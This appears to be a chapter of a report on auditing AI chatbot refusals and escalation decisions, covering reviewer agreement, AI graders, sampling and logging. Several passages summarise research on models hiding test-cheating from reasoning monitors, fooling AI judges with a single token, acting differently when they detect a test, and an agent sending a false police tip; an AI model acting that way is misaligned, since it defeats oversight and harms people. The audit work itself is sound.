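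Judges on the same court provide a better comparison. According to Ridgway and Ames, the eight active judges of the veterans' court dealt with 2,759 issues in fiscal year 2016. One judge sent back 26.3% of the issues before them, and another sent back 60.0%. If all eight had the same underlying rate, chance would typically have put the highest and lowest rates about 8 percentage points apart, or somewhat more because several issues can come from one appeal. Ridgway and Ames attribute much of the disagreement to precedents that can support almost any result. Some require the Board to discuss every issue the record raises, while others excuse it from discussing every piece of favourable evidence.

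Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The judges' published rates are enough to calculate the highest kappa the two most different judges could achieve. Suppose both read the same 100 issues and kept to their usual rates, rounded to 60% and 26%. They would agree most often if the stricter judge sent back every issue the more lenient judge did.

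| | Lenient judge sends back | Lenient judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge sends back | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Strict judge does not | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

They would agree on 66 issues. By chance, they would both send back 0.60 × 0.26 = 15.6% of issues and both leave 0.40 × 0.74 = 29.6% alone, for a total of 45.2%. So kappa is at most (0.66 − 0.452) / (1 − 0.452), or about 0.38. In practice it would almost certainly be lower, because the lenient judge would sometimes object to a decision that the strict judge accepted.

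Studies of scientific journals have directly measured how well reviewers agree, and those reviewers also judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 such studies and found an average kappa of 0.17. But journal reviewers also judge how important a paper is, which is more a matter of taste than whether a file supports a denial. An auditor with a written policy and a narrow question should do better, but she ought to measure her agreement with a second reviewer before relying on either one's judgments.

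Percent agreement alone can be misleading. If two reviewers each flag 6% of decisions at random, they will agree about 89% of the time because both pass nearly everything, but their kappa will be about 0. Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low for two careful reviewers when faults are rare and they disagree about only a handful of cases. It is therefore best to report the full two-by-two table.

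Reviewers who agree may all be missing the same information. Federal judges see only the disability denials that claimants choose to appeal. One of the agency's judges told Gelbach and Marcus that federal judges would understand why a case looked borderline if they saw more of the claims that the agency grants. An auditor who reads only refusals also lacks this comparison, and so does a colleague who checks her work on the same sample.

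### AI models as graders

An AI model can grade thousands of rationales in the time a person takes to read a few. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts by having both choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With two equally likely choices, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.62.

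But checking whether a reason is sound is a different task from choosing the better answer, and GPT-4 had weaknesses that matter more for it. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Some models also preferred padded answers, and models showed signs of favouring their own writing. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases, sometimes because a wrong answer misled it about a problem it could solve on its own. When given a reference solution, it misjudged only three. An auditor could likewise give an AI grader the policy and the case file to compare the rationale with.

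*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder weakness in models that grade an answer by comparing it with a correct one. Some accepted a response that consisted only of a colon, or of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A grader that rewards such a phrase may also reward a refusal that merely sounds reasoned.

Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but results from 2026 still depend heavily on the task. In the Oversight Board's test of political speech, automated labels mainly recorded whether a model had done what the user asked, and they agreed closely with human reviewers. Agreement varied more across the moderation criteria that Zhang and colleagues used. A human reader rejected most of the catch-all labels that Ranucci and colleagues checked.

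None of those three tasks required a model to decide whether a reason justified a decision. Before relying on an AI grader for that, an auditor should have experts grade a few hundred rationales from the system under audit, along with some fluent but unsound ones she wrote herself. She should report how often the grader passes the unsound rationales separately from its overall agreement with the experts. A grader that approved everything could agree with them 94% of the time if 94% of the rationales were sound.

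### What happens when reasons earn marks

People sometimes think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they decided.

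The Board's attorneys sent their memoranda after the judge had drafted the opinion, when, based on this research, the judge would probably be somewhat defensive. That may have contributed to the programme's failure, though nobody tested whether it did. An agency could apply the research by telling officials in advance that a reviewer may question any decision, without telling them which arguments the reviewer likes.

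Most of those experiments were short. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer one, in which more than a thousand people made forecasts over ten months. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning, both, or neither. Forecasters judged on accuracy were more accurate than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But being judged on reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

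This is fairly good evidence for auditing outcomes as well as reasons. It applies best where the right answer eventually becomes known, as with forecasts and many loans. Nobody learns later whether a chatbot was right to refuse, so its auditor would have to build a set of requests labelled with the right answers.

Officials can also avoid criticism of their reasons by postponing the decision. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2016, the share of issues on which the Board denied benefits fell from 45% to 24%, while the share it sent back to regional offices for more work rose from 37% to 54%. Its grant rate stayed between 12% and 15% from 2005 to 2016. Ridgway and Ames take this as evidence that the court's demands for better reasons mostly produced delay. Without a comparison group, nobody can be sure the court caused the change, and regional offices probably granted some of the claims that never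 returned to the Board. But a chatbot operator who grades only refusals should check whether the chatbot has started to escalate or give vague answers instead of refusing.

For a language model, grading can have a more direct effect, because a developer can use the grades to train it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often catch the cheating by reading the first model's visible reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, enough of this training led the model to keep cheating without mentioning it.

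Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether training makes models side with whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The run included no safety training, so the result may not describe the chatbots that companies release. The researchers measured whose wishes the model followed but did not test whether its stated reasons were faithful.

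Neither experiment suggests that merely reading a chatbot's reasons will corrupt them. If an outside auditor grades last month's refusals and the operator uses her findings only to rewrite an unclear rule, the model never receives her grades as a reward. The risk is much greater if the operator trains the model to score well with her, or with an AI grader that imitates her. The model could then learn to write the reasons she prefers while making the same decisions as before. To check for this, she would have to compare the model's decisions before and after training, using cases the operator had never seen.

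## How to audit an AI system's refusals

An auditor needs to know which requests a chatbot's policy tells it to refuse before she can judge how well it refuses. In Weidener and colleagues' biology benchmark, Grok 4.20 was the best of 19 models at distinguishing dangerous research targets from harmless ones. That ranking counts a refusal to work on a listed pathogen or toxin as correct. But the 141 prompts described legitimate research, and an operator that serves biologists may want its chatbot to help with all of them.

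Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose, and sent each to every model five times. An auditor can recalculate Youden's J by treating those 15 prompts as requests a model should refuse and all 141 research prompts as requests it should answer.

| Model | Clearly harmful prompts refused | Research prompts refused | J if the policy forbids dangerous targets | J if the policy allows all the research |
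|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks poor if the policy forbids work on dangerous targets, but it is the best of all 19 models if the policy allows the research. The last column is only a rough guide, because it relies on 15 prompts and a simple phrase search to identify refusals. Still, the extra prompts distinguish Gemini from Llama, which look alike by refusal rate alone. Both refused little of the research, but Llama also refused only one of 75 attempts to get plainly harmful help.

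An auditor can learn much less from this benchmark's reason codes. Nearly all the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the safety-policy code, but Anthropic did not assign it. AI judges chose the codes after reading the replies, and the researchers automatically gave the safety-policy code to replies that a provider's filter had blocked.

Refusals under that code varied widely by task. With a harmless human protein as the target, Anthropic's models refused 10% of prompts about predicting a structure and 84% of prompts about designing an enzyme. At the middle level of risk, they refused every prompt in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35% of prompts asking for data-analysis scripts. An auditor could show Anthropic these counts and ask whether it intends its policy to treat the tasks so differently.

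Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) scored models partly on their reasons for refusing, in a different benchmark also called *RefusalBench*. They took questions that models could answer from a document, then altered the question or the document in one of six ways, for example by giving two different figures for a company's revenue. The model had to answer or choose a code for its reason for refusing. If the document contained a contradiction but the model chose the code for missing information, it got no credit.

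The best score on refusals was 73.0% with single documents and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. When it refused, it often chose the wrong code.

The scores come from 2025 models that refused because of flawed evidence, so we can learn little from them about safety refusals today. The scoring method would work for safety rules only if the rules were distinct enough for each refusal to have one right code. It would not work with Europe's categories for moderation decisions, because they overlap.

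### When the count itself is wrong

In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined their own experiment on prompts designed to protect models that read images. They had counted refusals by searching replies for words such as "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical", which flagged 7,532 of 28,000 replies to harmless questions. When they used an AI model to judge the replies instead, they estimated that about 138 were refusals.

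The protective prompts caused most of the false flags. One of them instructed the model to consider whether the request involved "harmful, illegal, or unethical content", and many models repeated some of this wording before answering the question. The error was therefore much larger for some prompts than for others. Anyone who compared the prompts by keyword count would have concluded that the wordier ones caused refusals, but their main effect was to add refusal-related wording to the responses.

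The estimate of 138 is also uncertain. When the AI judge labeled some of the replies a second time, its two labels matched for 95.3% of them overall, but among one model's replies it seldom labeled the same reply a refusal both times. Even if the true number were five times as high, the keyword count would still be about 11 times too large.

The refusal rate also depends on what an auditor counts as a refusal. In Weidener and colleagues' data, the rate across all models was 30.2% for direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% with empty or irrelevant replies added, and 47.3% with partial answers added as well. An auditor should choose a definition before seeing the results, then hand-check some replies that the software counted as refusals and some that it did not.

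Some refusals contain no text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) looked for a hidden statistical mark in text written by Anthropic's models. The test asked a model to copy a short sentence containing a 40-digit number and finish it with one of four fruits. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of requests when the prompt showed the digits with spaces between them and asked for the number without spaces, but none when the prompt showed the same number without spaces. Two other Anthropic models refused no requests with spaced digits.

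The refusals came back without any text, so Desyatirikov could only vary the prompts and count refusals. The refusal rate was 0.1% with 25 spaced digits and 48% with 28. The last digit also mattered. The two versions of the prompt gave slightly different instructions, so spacing may not fully explain the results. An outsider could spend weeks narrowing this down, while somebody at Anthropic could perhaps settle it by looking up which component stopped the request and why.

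The refusals also spoiled the experiment. Desyatirikov had planned to call the result inconclusive if refusals clustered around particular numbers, and they did.

### A sample from a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day and refuses 20,000 of them. An auditor draws 400 refusals at random, and her reviewers find that 80 of them, or 20%, were wrong under the policy. Her estimate of the false refusals is

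20,000 × 0.20 = 4,000 a day

with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × 20,000 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) ≈ 780

She also samples 400 of the 980,000 answers, and her reviewers find none that the chatbot should have refused to give. Zero errors in 400 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/400, or 0.75%, which would mean 7,350 missed refusals a day.

From the two samples together, she can tell only that the chatbot plausibly catches somewhere between 69% and 100% of harmful requests. It correctly refuses about 16,000 a day and could miss anywhere from none to 7,350. If she read 4,000 answers instead of 400 and found no errors, the most it could plausibly miss would be 735, and it would catch at least 96%. At two minutes per case, reading 4,000 answers would take about 133 hours, compared with 13 hours for the 400 refusals.

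She can find missed refusals faster by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose the operator's filter gave a fairly high risk score to 20,000 of the answers but let them through. She reads 400 of those and finds 40 that the chatbot should have refused, which implies about 2,000 a day. The operator can start fixing those cases at once. But if she also reads 400 of the other 960,000 answers and finds no errors, as many as 7,200 missed refusals could remain among them, so her upper limit has hardly changed.

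An overall sample also includes too few refusals from small groups of users. If 3% of refusals are in Swahili, only about 12 of her 400 will be, and she could not tell a false-refusal rate of 20% from one of 40%. She would need a separate sample of Swahili refusals, weighted down to 3% when she calculates the overall rate.

### What to repair

The reviewers also judge whether the reason logged for each refusal was sound.

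| | In the sample | Estimated per day | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, sound reason | 280 | 14,000 | None; keep some as test cases |
| Right outcome, unsound reason | 40 | 2,000 | Find out what triggered the refusal and test similar harmless requests |
| Wrong outcome, sound reason | 10 | 500 | Correct or supply the facts; if the rule itself is bad, rewrite it |
| Wrong outcome, unsound reason | 70 | 3,500 | Clarify the rule, add examples or retrain, then draw a new sample |

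The auditor would have found 80 faulty refusals by checking only outcomes and 110 by checking only reasons. She finds 120 by checking both.

Auditors can easily neglect the 40 correct refusals with unsound reasons, because nobody was wrongly turned away. Suppose the chatbot refuses someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog, and the logged reason is that it does not discuss veterinary medicines, though no such rule exists. The refusal was right, but a farmer who asks about worming tablets may be refused for the same reason. An auditor can check for this by sending the chatbot ordinary questions about animal medicines and seeing whether it refuses them.

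To fix the ten wrong refusals with sound reasons, somebody has to look outside the model. A chatbot on a hospital's website might refuse a dosing question because it has no evidence that the user is a clinician, even though the hospital admits only clinicians to that page. Telling the model who its users are would fix this faster than retraining it. The estimate of 500 a day is also quite uncertain, because ten cases are compatible with anything from about 270 to 910 a day.

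The review form also needs a separate field where reviewers can note that a refusal followed the rules but the rules gave a bad result. Those comments should go to whoever writes the policy.

This sorting takes each stated reason at face value, so the auditor should also run a consistency test on the most common reasons.

Once the operator has made its repairs, the auditor could easily detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10% with a second sample of 400 refusals. A fall to 17% would be hard to distinguish from sampling error, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,600 refusals before the repairs and as many after. The auditor must also check that the chatbot didn't improve by refusing less. Her random sample of answers is too small to detect an extra 2,000 missed refusals a day, since it would contain about one of them on average. A fixed set of plainly harmful requests, like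 Weidener and colleagues' 15 but much larger, would be a better check.

### Answers with something left out

Refusals are often partial. In Weidener and colleagues' benchmark, 15.8% of all replies were partial answers. For dangerous targets, nine of the 18 frontier models tended to help but hedge and leave things out, which a plain count of refusals would miss.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the symptoms of an overdose of a common painkiller, the antidote, and the number of tablets that would be fatal. The policy allows the chatbot to explain the symptoms and the antidote but not to give the fatal number. If it refuses the whole request, it withholds information the user may urgently need. If it answers everything, it reveals the fatal number. It could also make both kinds of error in one response, by describing the symptoms and stating the fatal number but omitting the antidote.

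Reviewers can list the parts of a request, mark each one to be answered or withheld, and compare the list with what the chatbot delivered. This takes longer than a yes-or-no judgment, so an auditor might do it only for refusals and for answers in sensitive areas. She has to decide beforehand whether a total refusal counts as wrong when the policy allowed a partial answer. If it does, some of the 320 refusals that her reviewers called right would count as wrong, and the estimate of 4,000 false refusals a day would rise.

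The chatbot should also tell the user that it has left something out. A user who isn't told can't object to the omission or look for the rest elsewhere.

### What to log, and when

Most of this depends on records that the operator makes when the chatbot decides.

| What the operator logs | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the instructions given to the chatbot | To work out what the policy required |
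| The versions of the model, filter and policy | To rerun the decision, and to judge it by the rules in force that day |
| The component that stopped the request | To separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals |
| What the chatbot delivered and withheld | To count partial answers |
| The number of the rule, with a sentence on why it applies | To check the reason against the policy |
| The message that the user saw | To check that the user got the same reason |
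| The model's visible reasoning, if any | To look for reasons missing from the final message |

The number of the rule probably matters most. A reviewer can check "rule 14, because the user asks for quantities" in a minute.

If a filter stopped the request, the operator should log the filter's category and score, not an explanation from the model. Such an entry would have made Desyatirikov's blank refusals much easier to understand.

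An auditor also needs some record of why the chatbot let a request through. Writing a justification for 980,000 answers a day would be wasteful. The operator could have the model note which rules it considered for a random 1% of requests on sensitive subjects, as long as someone checks that writing the note doesn't change the decision.

### Who reviews the sample

Reviewers will find it hard to judge a request afresh if they already know that the chatbot refused it and have read a fluent explanation. To prevent this, the auditor can mix refusals and answers in one queue and hide the chatbot's decision at first. The reviewer reads each request and writes down what the policy requires before seeing what the chatbot did and judging its reason.

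Two people should review each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If the reviewers disagree about what a rule means, the auditor should record the disagreement as well as the final verdict, because the chatbot probably applies a rule erratically if two careful people read it differently. Someone who knows the subject should review questions about medicines or explosives. Otherwise a reviewer may approve a refusal because the request sounds alarming, which is very likely the mistake the chatbot made.

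AI graders can help label large numbers of replies once the auditor has tested them against experts. Weidener and colleagues used three AI judges from different companies, none of which had made a model in the main test. The judges gave three different labels to only 2% of the replies. The researchers infer that the labels differed on the kind of refusal, not on whether the reply was a refusal. That doesn't quite follow, because the researchers settled every three-way split by choosing the most restrictive label, but these splits were too rare to change the results much.

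The reviewers should not work for the team whose results depend on the error rate. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were in that position, and they used a standard under which few errors counted. If the operator's own staff do the reviews, an outsider could regrade a random tenth of them.

### Appeals as a repair and an alarm

A sample of 400 will hardly ever include a particular user's request, so a wrongly refused user needs a way to object and get an answer. The number of successful objections can't replace the sample, for the same reasons that appeals are a poor measure of content moderation, but comparing the two gives an estimate of how many wronged users get redress. If 900 users a day appeal successfully and the sample implies 4,000 false refusals a day, fewer than a quarter of wronged users are getting redress, and the operator should find out who the others are.

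The simplest appeal, running the request again, is a bad idea. Suppose the chatbot refuses a certain kind of harmful request nine times out of ten. On a second attempt, it would answer a tenth of the requests it had correctly refused, and anyone with bad intentions would learn to appeal every time. Asking the user for the missing information is safer. If the chatbot refused because it saw no sign that the user was a nurse, it could ask on appeal whether she is one and consider her reply. Some people will lie, so the policy has to specify which claims the chatbot may accept without proof.

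Speed matters more for a refusal than for a removed post, because someone asking what to do about a swallowed tablet can't wait until tomorrow. A person should still decide appeals with lasting consequences, such as those against an account suspension. If users win most of their appeals against a single rule, the operator should review that rule without waiting for the next audit.

### Why test prompts can't replace real traffic

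An auditor could avoid handling private conversations by writing all the requests herself. But newer models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states for signs that they had taken a situation for a test. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, this belief appeared to shape one of the model's choices. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not estimate how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

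A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also covers only cheating in one environment, and refusals may not respond the same way. But a model that recognised when it was being tested could refuse dangerous prompts more often than usual and harmless but alarming prompts less often, and so look better on both tests than it is in use.

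Reading the model's visible reasoning may not settle whether this is happening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. They focus on AI agents that work through long tasks, where another model often monitors the agent's actions and reasoning. An auditor of refusals reads the same kind of reasoning, so she has grounds to rely less on it and more on what the chatbot does with real users.

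An auditor can also use real traffic to measure how much the chatbot's refusal rate changes when it is being tested. She can take a random sample of past requests, remove the personal details, resend them through her test system and compare the two refusal rates. The sample must include requests regardless of whether the chatbot refused them the first time. If she replayed only refusals, the refusal rate would fall even if the chatbot could not detect the test, because a request that it refuses 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being answered on the second try.

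Suppose the chatbot refused 200 of 10,000 random requests from real users, but refuses 300 when the auditor replays them. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The chatbot may refuse more often when requests look like a test, or the replay may leave something out, such as the users' earlier conversations. Either way, the test system doesn't reproduce real use, so the auditor should be careful with any rate she measures on it.

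Invented prompts are still useful. Real users seldom ask for nerve agents, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a sample of real traffic about how the chatbot handles such requests. Invented prompts also stay the same from month to month, unlike users' questions.

### Reading private conversations

Refused requests are likely to be more private than most. People get refusals when they ask about drugs, sex, self-harm or trouble with the police, and few of them expect a stranger to read the exchange. This is a good reason to keep samples small. An audit of 400 refusals and 400 answers a month exposes 800 conversations out of about 30 million.

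Operators can reduce the intrusion further by removing names and addresses, keeping reviewers on a system that doesn't allow copying, and deleting the conversations afterwards. But whether a refusal was right may depend on personal details, such as whether the user is a nurse or is 15 years old. Software that strips out occupations and ages will make some clear cases impossible to judge, so reviewers need to be able to mark a case that way.

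Letting users opt out is fairer to them but makes the results less certain. Suppose 30% of refusals come from people who have opted out, or from businesses whose contracts forbid the operator to keep their data. Among the other 70%, reviewers find that a fifth of refusals are wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 14%, if every hidden refusal was right, to 44%, if every one was wrong. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the auditor should report how much of the traffic she couldn't see. For a business that keeps no conversations, the operator can still log the rule and the component that stopped each request, so that the auditor can count refusals by cause.

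### Access for outsiders

Everything described so far requires access to the operator's records, which outsiders usually don't have. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the arrangement falls well short of the promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, for example, and some must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with employees who are not on an approved list.

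Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and examine selected internal tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access isn't employee-like.

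None of this is designed to check refusals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concentrate on models "during training and internal use". Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and its terms do not mention users' requests or records of refusals. These priorities are reasonable, because a model that secretly works against its developer could do far more damage than one that wrongly refuses questions about cleaning products. But nobody in this programme is responsible for measuring how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses people.

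Some of the terms would suit a refusal audit. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work. But letting the company decline requests would be a serious problem. An assessor looking for examples of deception may miss some if a request is declined. If she is estimating a rate, the company can change the result by withholding particular records, much as platforms could by choosing which disputed posts to send to Appeals Centre Europe.

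An outside auditor of refusals would need to draw the sample herself from the complete log. She and the company would also need to agree, before she sees any results, that it can hide users' details but not the totals. Six weeks would probably be enough. She would not need the model's weights or source code, so a company worried about its secrets should find this easier to allow than the access Transluce is getting.

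She can easily test whether the log is complete. Using ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are hers, she sends 60 requests that the chatbot refuses, then looks for all 60 in the log. If the company had left out 5% of refusals at random, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A company that wanted to hide something would be more likely to leave out refusals on one embarrassing subject than to omit them at random, so she should spread her requests across the subjects it would most want to hide.

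## How to audit decisions to escalate

A user whose request is wrongly refused knows it at once and can try another chatbot, but a user whom a company wrongly reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive. If the company decides not to report someone, probably nobody outside it will ever learn that it considered doing so. An auditor of escalations therefore gets little help from complaints and often can't tell which decisions were mistakes.

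### Four places a case can go

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of possible violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

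Escalation to a crisis service usually works differently, because the user decides whether to call. ChatGPT, for example, shows local crisis resources to a user in distress. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

An AI agent can also pass a decision to its own supervisor. If an agent doing a firm's accounts finds payments to a supplier that doesn't seem to exist, it should normally ask the manager, who may know of an innocent explanation.

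| Escalation to | Cost if needless | Cost if missed |
|---|---|---|
| An internal reviewer | An employee reads a private conversation | No person ever considers the case |
| A crisis service | The user sees a phone number she doesn't need | A suicidal user may get no help |
| The police | Officers question or arrest someone harmless | Someone may carry out an attack |
| The agent's supervisor | The supervisor loses a few minutes | The agent acts on a wrong guess |

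Escalations such as crisis messages and police reports have such different consequences that a single escalation rate would be useless. It would mostly count crisis messages, so a tenfold rise in police reports might not show up in it.

An agent can also skip its supervisor and go straight to an authority. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

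An auditor who began with the company's list of police referrals would have missed this tip, because nobody at the company had decided to send it. Auditors should also search the agents' outgoing messages and web forms for contact with the police or other authorities, then compare the results with the list. Any contact missing from the list needs investigating, even if the information in it was true. An automatic search could run every day.

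### An averted attack looks like a false alarm

Suppose a company reports a user who has been describing an attack on his workplace. Officers visit him, he says he was only angry, and no attack follows. Perhaps the visit stopped him or he was never going to do it, but the record is the same either way. If the company doesn't report him and no attack follows, it closes the file and probably never reopens it.

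A bank learns which of its borrowers repay. A company that handles threats gets clear evidence of whether it decided correctly only when someone it knew about commits an attack, and attacks are rare. Those cases also invite hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows that a user went on to kill people will find the warning signs obvious, although hundreds of harmless users may have written much the same things.

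An auditor therefore has to grade most of these decisions on what the reviewers could have known at the time. This makes the recorded reason more important than it is for refusals, where she can often tell the right answer by reading the request. Later events still provide some evidence. If officers find a weapon and a written plan, the referral was very probably right, but she learns little if they find nothing.

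### One flag in a thousand

Rare events also make it hard to flag the right people. Imagine a service with 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its detector is extremely good. It catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, but 0.1% of 99,999,900 people is about 100,000. In odds:

odds that a flagged user is planning violence = (100 / 99,999,900) × (0.99 / 0.001) ≈ 0.001

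About one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 1,000 harmless people for each person who was planning an attack.

Human reviewers have to close that gap. The table shows the results if they recognise 90% of the 99 planners who reach them, or 89 people, and make mistakes about everyone else at different rates.

| Share of harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer to the police | Harmless users referred | Planners referred | Share of referrals that are right |
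|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 89 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 89 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 89 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89 | 90% |

A team that correctly clears 99% of harmless users would still report about 11 of them for every planner. For half its referrals to be correct, it would have to clear about 99.9% of harmless users.

Reviewing flags is affordable, since about ten people could get through 100,000 in a year at ten minutes each. Reviewing them accurately is harder, because the reviewers read the same text as the detector and may make the same mistakes. Both could mistake a novelist's convincing scene for a real plan, or miss a real planner who asks only about maintaining a rifle.

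Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five leaders in behavioural threat assessment, a field in which teams trained in mental health and policing gather information about a worrying person and decide how to intervene. These teams can get helpful information from a school or family that a chatbot company can't see. It might therefore be reasonable for the company to aim for one correct referral in ten, as long as the referrals go to such a team rather than an armed patrol.

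The company could also make its detector stricter. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless users but caught 80 planners instead of 99, about one flag in 126 would identify a planner. Reviewers would have a much easier job, but they would never see the other 20 planners.

Boredom can also make reviewers miss real cases, since a reviewer who reads 30 flags a day would meet a real planner about once every seven weeks. An auditor can test whether reviewers would notice one by adding realistic invented cases to the queue. If reviewers escalate 90 of 100 such cases, their true detection rate for cases like these is probably between about 82% and 95%. Somebody has to be ready to intercept the invented cases before they reach the police.

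### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

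OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered a referral in June but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who poses an imminent risk might not discuss a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat violators had missed. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

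If an auditor crosses outcome with reason, as for the bank's loan denials, she can place the June decision in more than one cell.

| Explanation | Cell | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The chats showed no imminent plan, and the threshold was too strict | Wrong outcome, sound reason | The threshold |
| The chats looked ambiguous, but the police knew more | Wrong outcome, sound reason | The company's access to outside information |
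| The chats did show a credible and imminent threat | Wrong outcome, unsound reason | How reviewers apply the threshold |

If the first explanation is correct, an auditor who graded strictly by the June policy would have marked the outcome correct. She would have needed a standard from outside the policy to find anything wrong with it.

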